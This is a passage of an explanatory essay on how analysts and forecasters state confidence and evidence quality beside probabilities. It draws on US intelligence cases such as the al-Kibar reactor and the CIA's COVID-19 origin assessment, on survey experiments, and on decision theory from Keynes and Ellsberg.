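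ODNI's directive has no such table for confidence and doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low". Confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts may omit the confidence level, but they should still explain what causes the uncertainty (such as old or missing information), how far the judgment depends on assumptions, and what developments would change it. If they do state a confidence level, they must not put it in the same sentence as a probability term, because readers confuse the two.

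### How the two scales came apart

The agencies arrived at this rule slowly, according to an internal paper from their own college, the National Intelligence University (2024). In the 1950s analysts used "confidence" much as statisticians do, to describe margins of error around figures such as Soviet production. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving percentages for probability and letters for the quality of the sources, then dropped the experiment. Explicit confidence levels became common in the early 2000s but had no agreed meaning. They appear without explanation in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, a joint judgment of the agencies that turned out to be badly wrong.

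Congress responded in 2004 by requiring agencies to "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence" in their judgments. The 2007 directive implemented this without defining the levels, so each agency wrote its own criteria. All of them emphasised the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Senior officials complained that they couldn't tell what the ratings meant. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, told analysts on the most senior products to state probability and confidence separately, and in 2015 ODNI extended this to all the agencies. The researchers found that the confusion continued, and that analysts seemed to use "moderate" by default in most products. They asked colleagues whether they preferred better guidance, a rebuilt concept, a replacement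 or no change.

Their paper includes two invented forecasts. In one, Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and the analysts have moderate confidence. In the other, the invasion is almost certain and confidence is low. The researchers call the first combination plausible and the second nonsensical because, in their view, weak evidence limits how extreme a probability can be. Similarly, the IPCC's guidance is that authors should normally have high confidence before they state a likelihood. But intelligence officials had already defended a combination much like the second in an important case.

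### The reactor at al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria, at a site the Americans called al-Kibar. The following April, US officials told reporters what they had known about it (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). They had given President George W. Bush four conclusions, with different levels of confidence.

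| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear work | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher after the strike |
| The reactor was meant to supply a weapons programme | Low |

The officials had dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building, and had matched its windows, doors and ducts to satellite images. They inferred the weapons programme by ruling out other purposes. The reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, and they saw no use for its plutonium except in weapons. They also judged that Syria would not have accepted the expense and political risk for anything less than a bomb. But they had no sign of the other parts of a weapons programme, above all a plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel.

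Reporters found this hard to follow. One asked whether the Americans had told Israel they had low confidence that the reactor was for weapons. An official answered that the rating was "not more or less sure", only a way to separate conclusions backed by a large body of evidence from those that weren't. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls in his memoir telling Bush that of course the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but that he could offer that judgment only with low confidence because he couldn't find the rest of the programme.

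The explanation did not persuade everyone. *Cloak and stagger*, a May 2008 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, called the low-confidence finding a "bizarre conclusion" after so much proof that the reactor existed. It treats "low confidence" as though the officials doubted that Syria wanted a bomb, but their direct uncertainty about the reactor's purpose was small and their indirect uncertainty was large.

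The officials counted only evidence about this particular programme. The Sylvania researchers could reply that knowledge of why countries build such reactors is evidence too, and that if it was strong enough to justify near certainty, the officials should have rated it higher. ICD 203 allows analysts to base confidence on their sources, their logic and their understanding of the topic, so it does not settle the matter for al-Kibar, where the sources were thin but the logic seemed strong.

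### What "confidence" mixes together

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think the word "confidence" covers too much. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), they divide it into three parts: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. All three concern what they call second-order uncertainty, meaning an analyst's uncertainty about which probability the evidence supports.

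The reliability of the available evidence describes how far a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst already believed. The number of sources is only a rough guide to reliability, since one decisive source can be enough, as one credible eyewitness can be in a trial. One proposal is to measure reliability, in principle, by comparing the analyst's view with the view the same evidence would support for somebody who began with no opinion.

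Suppose an analyst must say how likely a militia leader is to carry out a threat. Comparable leaders carried out 18 of 20 threats, and this one has made four and carried out two. If the analyst gives the other leaders' record full weight, the estimate is

(18 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 83%

A colleague who ignores the other leaders can start, by a common statistical convention, from one imaginary threat carried out and one not, and gets

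(1 + 2) / (2 + 4) = 50%

The 33-point gap comes from prior belief. That belief may be sound, but the analyst who reports 83% is relying mostly on information about other people.

The range of reasonable opinion is how widely the probability could vary among plausible views. It resembles a confidence interval but covers disagreement about assumptions as well as sampling error. Both better evidence and prior beliefs can narrow it. In the militia example, the same statistical model puts the standard deviation of the first analyst's uncertainty at about 7 points and the colleague's at about 19, so the first analyst is surer of the right figure despite relying less on the case. Climate projections, by contrast, come from detailed simulations that leave little room for prior belief, yet teams with different models reach quite different answers.

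Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further work. It depends on the time and money available, as well as on how firmly the analyst holds the view. One more threat would move the colleague's 50% to 57% if the leader carried it out and to 43% if not, but if the leader makes no further threat before the government has to decide, the estimate will stay at 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate made in 2018 relied on speculation and left wide room for disagreement, but a few more months of study were unlikely to change it. The next section describes resilience, a closely related property.

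The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study shows a tied race, or because the analyst hasn't looked at the race. A doctor may tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely because few people have it, or because a battery of tests found no sign of it. Probabilities can also differ when the reasoning behind them is equally reliable. A card drawn from a shuffled deck has a one in two chance of being black, a one in four chance of being a diamond and a one in thirteen chance of being an ace.

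### What each part should change in a decision

| Part of confidence | Main bearing on a decision, for Friedman and Zeckhauser |
|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | Whether leaders can justify causing harm |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Whether a choice will seem legitimate, and which disagreements leaders should examine |
| Responsiveness to new information | Whether to act now or wait |

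In the standard theory of rational choice, people should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the best total. A 60% chance based on rumour then counts as much as a 60% chance based on documents. Many people would still treat them differently, which most decision theorists see as a mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser don't dispute the theory, but argue that reliability matters for ethical and political reasons, because many people think it wrong for a government to harm someone without concrete grounds. Courts exclude hearsay and stereotypes for this reason, even when a jury would find them convincing.

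They apply the same reasoning to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration justified it as preventing a threat, and analysts based their judgment that Iraq probably had weapons programmes largely on Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, has written that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask "how confident they were in their judgments", rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. The 2002 estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, but that could have meant a 90% chance, or that most analysts agreed on a 60% chance.

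The range of reasonable opinion also mattered in the decision to go to war in Iraq. State Department analysts disputed that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium, and many observers think the administration should not have gone to war without answering their objections. Most American criminal trials have a formal version of this requirement, because the jury must be unanimous.

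Bush declined to bomb the reactor at al-Kibar. Hayden recalls him reasoning that his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, and that low confidence in a weapons programme made it very difficult to justify claiming one. Friedman and Zeckhauser think responsiveness also played a part. In their account, the agencies could still learn more and the reactor was years from yielding material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. (In the case of Osama bin Laden's compound, by contrast, the agencies had run out of ways to learn more.) The officials who spoke to reporters in 2008 gave a shorter timeline. They said that the reactor could have started running at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely, and that Israel thought the danger too great to wait. Since weak evidence and the chance of learning more both favoured delay, the case can't show how much each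 influenced Bush.

### Testing the three parts on national security officials

An experiment can vary the parts of an estimate one at a time. In August 2016 Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 people at the National War College, where American officers and civilian officials study in mid-career. Of those invited, 88% took part, a high rate for a survey of officials. Among the participants, 32% came from civilian agencies and 12% were officers from other countries.

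Each participant judged three proposals: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and limits on air travel after a reported plot. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that five captured Americans were inside a compound at 60% or 75%. They had "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, disagreed minimally or significantly, and thought further investigation could, or would not, substantially change their assessment. The researchers varied these four details at random, giving 16 possible combinations. Participants then rated four statements from 1 to 7: that leaders should approve the proposal, that they should gather more information, that acting would be ethically problematic, and that it would be hard to defend to the public.

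Each of the three parts, and the probability itself, had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. The probability, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of learning more all significantly affected approval. The effect of the evidence's reliability on approval narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with p = 0.06. If reliability had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 6 times in 100, so the result is weak evidence that reliability affects approval. Reliability had its largest effect on judgments of whether an action would be hard to defend in public, as Friedman and Zeckhauser expected.

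The prospect of learning more influenced willingness to delay at least twice as much as it influenced any other rating. Disagreement also had its largest effect on willingness to delay, although the researchers had expected it to matter most in ethical and political judgments. The table gives the average agreement that leaders should gather more information first.

| | Estimate could change with more work | Estimate would not change | Difference |
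|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 | 0.31 (p = 0.10) |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 | 0.88 (p < 0.001) |
| Difference | 0.12 (p = 0.53) | 0.70 (p < 0.001) | |

When more work could change the estimate, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When it couldn't, they were more willing to act, but much less so if the analysts disagreed. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the gaps of 0.88 and 0.70 correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.5 and 0.4, which is large for changing one phrase in a paragraph. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that people first ask whether they would learn anything by waiting, and let disagreement hold them back only if they wouldn't. It is unclear what waiting would achieve in that case. Perhaps participants hoped the analysts would settle their differences, or didn't want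 to order a raid while experts disagreed.

Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against using the size of these effects to predict real decisions, which involve pressures that a short scenario leaves out. The study is also limited because it asked participants what leaders should do, but not how probable they now thought it was that the hostages were there. An officer who read "little reliable evidence" may have privately lowered the 75% estimate and supported the raid less for that reason. The results show that officials responded to all three descriptions, but not that they treated them as separate from the probability.

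### Can untrained people make the same distinctions?

Analysts would also have to be able to rate the parts separately. In June 2016 Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person answered 10 political questions drawn at random from a set of 20, which included the chance that Hillary Clinton would win that year's presidential election. For each question people gave a probability, then rated on a 5-point scale whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether more study could change their answer.

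Respondents gave the same rating to all three parts only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings were at least three points apart. Correlations between the ratings ran from 0.27 to 0.53, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Careless clicking could also produce differences, so the researchers looked for patterns that held across people. After allowing for the probability, the other two ratings and who was answering, 65% of the question-by-question differences were statistically significant.

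The patterns make sense. People said they had unusually little reliable information on whether anyone would kill or capture al-Qaeda's leader that year. They thought reasonable people could easily disagree about whether Barack Obama's approval rating would end the year above 50%. On whether Congress would pass gun control, they thought more study was unusually unlikely to change their minds. On Clinton's election, they said they had a lot of reliable evidence and settled views, but accepted that others might disagree.

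Clinton lost, but one surprise can't show whether a probability was right. The study tested whether people use the three ratings consistently, not whether forecasts with better ratings come true more often. The second question is at least as important for anyone relying on a confidence level.

### Reading a one-word level

Friedman and Zeckhauser's results suggest people handle abstract statements about evidence fairly well. Two later papers, which used the confidence levels that agencies print, had less encouraging results.

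In two experiments reported in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022), 481 and 624 people were asked to turn probability and confidence terms into numbers. The first group included 41 intelligence analysts. A lower confidence level should widen the range around an estimate without moving it. If "likely" with high confidence suggests 65% to 75%, low confidence might suggest 55% to 85%. Instead, both experts and nonexperts mistakenly let confidence terms change the estimate more than the width of the range. Climate scientists in the IPCC survey similarly shifted their ranges towards 50% when confidence was medium.

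Some of the trouble may come from the arithmetic rather than the idea of confidence. About a quarter of the experts and over half of the nonexperts gave inconsistent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when other tasks separated the questions about their best estimate and its limits. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words. Most nonexperts also preferred numbers, while the experts were split about equally.

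Like Friedman and Zeckhauser, Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, used descriptions of three overseas military operations, but added confidence levels to the reports. The first two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants, compared four formats. One group saw only the probability phrase and the confidence level. A second group also got a table translating the phrases into numbers, and a third got a revised table in which the ranges depended on the confidence level. The fourth group saw the range for the stated confidence level printed directly after the phrase.

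Numbers helped people understand phrases such as "likely" but did not help them understand confidence levels. Participants did not widen or narrow their ranges appropriately for different confidence levels, and the levels did not properly guide their views on approving or delaying the operations. Duke had expected the revised table to fix this. In a third experiment with 510 people, telling participants the source of the analyst's uncertainty made their approval of the operations correspond better to the confidence level.

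Differences in expertise can't fully explain why Friedman and Zeckhauser's participants did better, because Irwin and Mandel's analysts also confused the two scales. The wording seems a better explanation. The War College participants read that analysts had little reliable evidence, or that further work would not change their view. A reader can see from these plain descriptions what to do about the problem. "Low confidence" leaves the reader to guess whether the evidence is thin, the experts are divided or better information is on its way. Readers can easily assume the phrase has its ordinary meaning, that the speaker isn't very sure.

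The studies also used different tasks. Irwin and Mandel asked for numerical ranges, which is harder than saying whether a raid should go ahead, while Friedman and Zeckhauser gave participants a percentage. Duke's third experiment comes closest to showing that the explanation itself makes the difference, but it found an improvement in decisions, not in the ranges people gave. None of these studies randomly assigned people to see either a one-word level or the three descriptions for the same judgment, which would be the direct test.

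### The CIA and the origin of COVID-19

The CIA had long said it could not decide between a laboratory and a natural origin for COVID-19. In January 2025 it announced that it now assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin" based on the available reporting, and added that both remained plausible (CBS News, *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*, 2025).

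"More likely than" is a modest claim about probability. It ranks a research-related origin ahead of a natural one without giving the margin, which could be anything from a slight lean to near certainty. The "low confidence" label meant that the basis for even this ranking was weak, and CBS News took it to suggest that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The spokesperson also put the confidence level and the probability in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids in the agencies' analytic products. In the al-Kibar case, "low confidence" was attached to a conclusion that officials firmly believed, whereas on COVID-19 the CIA attached it to a comparison and kept both possibilities open.

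Friedman and Zeckhauser's division fits the case well. The evidence was limited, and the change was not based on new intelligence. Analysts had re-examined existing material on the virus, its spread and conditions in Chinese laboratories after William Burns, the outgoing director, asked them to reach a conclusion. The range of opinion was wide. The FBI and the Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory origin, but as many as five other intelligence bodies leaned towards a natural origin or were undecided. Further work was unlikely to help much, since officials said the question might never be resolved without Chinese cooperation. Readers would therefore have been wrong to take "low confidence" to mean that a firmer answer was coming.

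Headline writers treated the "low confidence" label differently. CBS News included it. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* (2025) kept the probability but left the confidence level for the text of the story. The Daily Mail dropped both, writing that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback judged in *Did CIA conclude SARS-CoV-2 came from Chinese lab* that this headline misrepresented the agency.

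Politicians went further. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the day of the release that the CIA had found the laboratory theory "the most plausible explanation" and that the most important thing now was to make China pay. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025), the White House press secretary called a laboratory leak "the confirmable truth" in late January, and a White House web page presented it as the "true origins" of the disease in April. By May, the president's budget request described it as "now confirmed by several intelligence agencies" in support of a proposed cut of nearly $18 billion to the National Institutes of Health. All the agencies that favoured a laboratory origin had done so with low or moderate confidence, and they did not agree on which laboratory.

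Misunderstanding the label can explain only part of this, because officials who wrote "confirmed" had also dropped "more likely". When FactCheck.org asked about the basis for the certainty, a White House spokesman said the agencies' assessments had "substantiated" the theory.

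## Whether evidence quality can be expressed inside the probability

Readers often misread confidence levels, and one response is to drop them. A forecaster who doubts the evidence can instead allow for that doubt when choosing the probability, so that readers have only one number to understand.

1. A probability should already reflect everything the forecaster knows, including how weak the evidence is.
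2. Somebody making a one-off decision needs only that probability and the value of each outcome.
3. So a separate statement of evidence quality adds nothing.

### What a single number leaves out

The idea that a probability should reflect weak evidence is sound advice for forecasters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some officers are plotting a coup, and an informant then reports a plot. If the informant is right nine times in ten, the analyst should move to 90%. If the informant is right only six times in ten, the analyst should move to 60%, which already allows for the weakness of the source.

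Many published figures make no allowance for weak evidence. The *Lancet*'s 5.5% for eye protection came from the pooled studies, and the reviewers expressed their doubts only in the word "low". An intelligence analyst's "likely" may already allow for thin sources. If it does, a reader who moves the estimate towards 50% on seeing "low confidence" counts the weakness twice. Readers can't tell whether the author has already made the adjustment unless the author explains.

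Even when a probability takes the quality of the evidence into account, readers can't tell from the number how good the evidence was. A 60% estimate may rest on one poor informant or on years of files that point both ways. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, from its "weight", which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but, Keynes wrote, "it will always increase its 'weight'". He gave the example of two urns, one known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls and the other holding them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a white ball is ½ from either urn, but the ½ has more weight for the first.

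Weight also differs from a margin of error. More evidence usually narrows the margin, but Keynes noticed that it can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a quantity may be anything from 5 to 9 and is most probably 5. If new evidence rules out 6 and 7, the remaining possibilities may be more spread out than before, although the researcher knows more.

Keynes was unsure whether weight mattered in practice. He thought it plausible that people should consider it when making decisions, but struggled to find a clear example. He also saw no principle for deciding how much evidence to collect before acting. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) describes a footnote there that distinguishes "very uncertain" from "very improbable".

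### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg used a pair of urns like Keynes's in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) to challenge the premise that you need only the probability to make a decision. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

Most people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But they preferred Urn II, where the odds were known, to Urn I, whether they were betting on red or on black. No set of probabilities can explain both preferences. The chances of red and black add up to 1 in each urn, so if red is more probable in Urn II than in Urn I, black must be less probable. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

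Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring D to C implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

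and therefore that black is more probable than red. This pattern breaks the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. If two bets pay the same when some event happens, the size of that shared payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same on yellow, and so do C and D.

Ellsberg thought these people were responding to the quality of their information, which he called its ambiguity. He proposed a rule that combines the best guess of a bet's value with the worst value that still seems reasonable:

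score = ρ × best guess + (1 − ρ) × worst reasonable value

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best guess. If the prize is worth 6 units and ρ is ¼, bets A to D score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which gives the common pattern of choices. If ρ rises to ¾, B scores 1.5 and C scores 3.5, so both gaps shrink. Someone who follows this rule needs to know the quality of the evidence as well as the probability.

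Ellsberg gathered answers informally, many from fellow theorists. He reported that Savage himself had wanted to keep choices that broke the principle. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments run since. Most people prefer known odds when they stand to win something, though some studies have found the opposite for losses.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage asking why anyone would count the worst possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. His imagined subject answers that the best estimate is good enough for "betting with pennies", but that when the stakes are high it also makes sense to ask how bad things could reasonably get.

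In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as paying attention to sunk costs or avoiding information. Suppose, in the 90-ball urn example, that you prefer D (black or yellow) to C (red or yellow), and somebody offers to tell you, before you choose, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, you are choosing between red and black, and you prefer red because you know how many red balls there are. Accepting therefore leaves you in effect with C, which you like less than D, so by your own standards you would do better to refuse free information.

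This objection seems harder to answer than the complaint about double counting, but it hasn't settled the dispute. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, agree that the standard approach, which represents all uncertainty by a single set of probabilities, does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. A forecaster also can't leave out the quality of the evidence merely because ambiguity aversion may be an error, since readers who want to be cautious about poorly known odds then couldn't act on that preference.

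### Two forecasters who both say 50%

In Ellsberg's examples, people must bet without looking inside the urn. Real decision-makers can often wait and learn more first, and when they can, the quality of the evidence matters even to someone with no ambiguity aversion.

Suppose two forecasters are asked whether a repeated event, such as a machine passing a test, will happen next time. Both say 50%, one from long experience and the other from none. Statisticians can describe their beliefs about the machine's long-run success rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), in which *a* and *b* work like counts of past successes and failures. The estimate is

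*a* / (*a* + *b*)

and each new success adds 1 to *a*. The experienced forecaster has Beta(50, 50). The novice has Beta(1, 1), the same starting point as the analyst in the militia example who ignored other leaders.

Acting gains 1 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, so at probability *p* it is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

At 50% that is 0 for both. But suppose they may watch one trial first, and then act only if it succeeds.

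| | Experienced forecaster | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 50% | 50% |
| Value of acting now | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate after a success | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Value of acting after a success | 0.010 | 0.333 |
| Estimate after a failure | 49.5% | 33.3% |
| Value of seeing one trial first | 0.005 | 0.167 |

The last row is half the value of acting after a success, because the trial succeeds half the time and both forecasters do nothing after a failure. Watching one trial is worth about 34 times as much to the novice as to the experienced forecaster. If waiting for the trial lowers the payoff by 0.05, the novice should wait and the experienced forecaster should not. Even unlimited trials would be worth only about 0.04 to the experienced forecaster, compared with 0.25 to the novice.

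Weak evidence does not always make waiting worthwhile. If acting gained 3 instead of 1, it would be the better choice at any probability above 25%. The novice's probability after seeing a failure would be 33.3%, so the novice would still act, and watching one trial would be worth nothing.

The quality of the evidence also matters when combining forecasts. Suppose the novice sees one success that the experienced forecaster missed, and moves to 66.7%. A simple average of the two forecasts is 58%. Adding the new success to the experienced forecaster's record gives 51/101, or 50.5%, which is a better estimate because the experienced forecaster has nearly all the evidence. A manager who saw only "50%" and "67%" could not calculate that estimate.

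### How a president should read a spread of estimates

Before the raid in Abbottabad, Pakistan, Barack Obama had to combine estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in the compound. They ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and he complained that they gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that for a choice between acting and not acting, a range of probabilities always implies a single number.

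Suppose two urns look the same, but 40% of the marbles in one are red and 80% in the other. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of drawing red. Anyone who considers 40% and 80% equally plausible but acts on a probability below 60% is giving the lower figure extra weight, which contradicts their judgment that the two are equally plausible. If the higher figure is twice as plausible, the probability is 67%.

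Michael Morell, by then the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at 60%, most officials were near 80%, and the head of the CIA team searching for bin Laden said 95%. Averaging 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% gives 69%, well above the president's "50–50". Friedman and Zeckhauser think the lowest estimates deserved less than equal weight because they came from a team told to be sceptical. Leaving out the 40% raises the average to 78%. The team leader who said 95% may also have been biased. Bin Laden was there, but one outcome can't show which estimate was best.

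Friedman and Zeckhauser call ambiguity aversion a fallacy and think caution belongs in the evaluation of outcomes. An adviser who adjusted probabilities out of caution would understate the chance that bin Laden had been found but overstate the chance of a terrorist attack. Four years later they argued that reliable evidence can help justify harming others, but for ethical and political reasons that do not affect the probability.

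Averaging also assumes that the advisers have the same evidence. Morell said that they were "all looking at the same things", so it was reasonable here. In another case, Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start at 5% for an attack by one country on its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst has found evidence that the other lacks, so the combined estimate should be higher than either. If the two discoveries are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

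odds = (0.30/0.70) × (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.05/0.95) ≈ 5.4

or about 84%. Whoever combines the estimates needs to know what each one is based on.

A single probability also isn't enough to decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three ways a 70% estimate might change within a month. The table adds the value of waiting in each case, using the stakes from the example of the two forecasters and before subtracting any loss from delay.

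| Outlook for the month | Possible estimates at the end | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0 |
| Small shifts | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 0.05 |
| A definite answer possible | 100% (35% chance), 0% (15% chance) or still 70% (50% chance) | 0.15 |

The possible later estimates must average 70% in every row, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise should raise it today. Obama had to compare the value of waiting with the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave.

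### Stating resilience beside the probability

Some forecasters now state how much they expect an estimate to change. The idea is popular on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The forum's *Credal resilience* page defines a probability as more resilient the less its holder expects it to change in response to new evidence.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues against rounding a number to show that it is a guess. Someone whose best guess is 12% may say "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming falsely precise. Lewis objects that rounding loses information. If a charity multiplies the chance of a famine by other estimates, rounding 12% to 10% makes the result a sixth too low. Vague words don't convey the size of the uncertainty either.

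He suggests giving the exact figure and a separate statement of its resilience. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine at 12% but say they expect another five hours of work to move the figure by 6 percentage points. They could also give a 95% range for the answer that a panel of excellent forecasters would reach, such as 0% to 45%. Forecasters can check such statements, for example by doing the five hours of work and recording how far the estimate moves.

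Lewis admits that adding a statement of resilience is excessive if you are only telling a friend when you will be home. A listener may also assume that "12%" came from an expert and forget the rest of the sentence. Resilience is not the same as evidence quality. Estimates of the origin of COVID-19 may hardly change for years because no new evidence is coming, even though the existing evidence is weak. A statement of resilience therefore needs to specify a period or an amount of further work, and readers who want to know how good the evidence is need more information.

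### Turning doubts about studies into a wider interval

Medical statisticians have a more elaborate way of putting evidence quality into the number. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) applied it to eight studies of anti-D injections for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. If such a woman carries a Rhesus-positive baby, she may start to make antibodies that can harm a later baby. Anti-D, a blood product, helps to prevent this, and the question was whether to offer it routinely during pregnancy. Only one study was a randomised trial. Many compared treated women with women from earlier years, and several used doses other than the one planned for Britain.

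Turner and colleagues first wrote down the exact question, then imagined a flawless version of each study. Differences between the real study and the flawless one, such as patients dropping out, were internal biases. Differences between the flawless study and the question, such as the dose, were external biases. Four assessors, the paper's own authors, read the studies and judged how large an apparent effect each bias might produce even if the treatment did nothing. They marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. For biases that simply add to a study's result, the adjustment is

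adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

on a logarithmic scale. The expected bias shifts the estimate, and the assessors' uncertainty about the bias widens its interval. Other biases, such as a dose that was too high, make the treatment effect larger or smaller in proportion, and a longer formula handles those.

| | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
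|---|---|---|
| All eight studies | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) |
| One weak Swedish study | 0.24 (0.05 to 1.10) | 0.37 (0.03 to 4.68) |

An odds ratio of 0.25 means that the odds of developing antibodies were a quarter as high with the injections. The pooled estimate barely changed, but its variance almost tripled, as if the reviewers had discarded about 60% of the cases. The evidence for the treatment was still strong. Each assessor's judgments, used alone, gave a pooled odds ratio between 0.25 and 0.31.

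The same arithmetic can show what range the "low" rating for eye protection might imply. Suppose a reviewer thinks that goggle wearers' better masks and other precautions could by themselves have produced a relative risk probably between 0.5 and 1. Adjusting the pooled relative risk of 0.34 (0.22 to 0.52) for that possible bias gives 0.48 (0.22 to 1.07). The reviewer's range is invented, and a proper analysis would adjust each study separately. But the new interval, unlike the original, overlaps with that of the Norwegian glasses trial (0.75 to 1.50).

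The adjusted interval depends on the assessors' judgment, and readers can't tell from its width how much of the uncertainty came from sampling and how much from opinion. Turner and colleagues treated the biases as independent, and expected that allowing for flaws shared by several studies would widen the interval further. Research on how much particular flaws usually distort results can replace some of the guesswork. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, by Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, aims to combine this research with assessors' opinions.

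### Doubts that are hard to convert

Some doubts are difficult to quantify. Turner and colleagues' method adjusts the studies that reviewers have, so it leaves out publication bias, which concerns missing studies.

Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that the weight of evidence has no standard measure either. Counting worked for the two forecasters because every observation was of the same kind. It is much less clear how to count a satellite photograph, an intercepted phone call and an informant's story. Peden defends a proposal to measure weight by the imprecision of the probability that the evidence supports, which requires giving up the single number. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey several theories that give it up.

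Doubt about the model is even harder to express in the probability. The calculation for the experienced forecaster assumed that the next trial would resemble the earlier ones. If someone has replaced the machine, the long record may be worthless. The forecaster can allow for this by assigning, say, a 10% chance that the record is irrelevant. The estimate is still 50%, but after one success it rises to 52.1% instead of 50.5%, and watching a trial is worth 0.021 instead of 0.005. The calculation now includes the doubt, but the 10% is a guess with little evidence behind it, and the forecaster must first think of the possibility that the machine was replaced.

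An analyst can't assign a probability to an explanation that nobody has thought of. Friedman and Zeckhauser call it "ignorance" when people can't list the possible answers, and they exclude such cases from their argument that a range always implies a single number.

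## Evidence labelled high, low or not labelled: the eye-protection experiments

When analysts can't build a doubt into the number, they have to state it beside the number. Schneider and colleagues ran two experiments on how readers respond to such statements in the autumn of 2020, with 2,140 American adults in all. They used the *Lancet*'s eye-protection infographic, which let them keep the percentages fixed and change only the rating next to them. They wanted to know whether people respond to the level on a quality label, and how they interpret an estimate that has no label.

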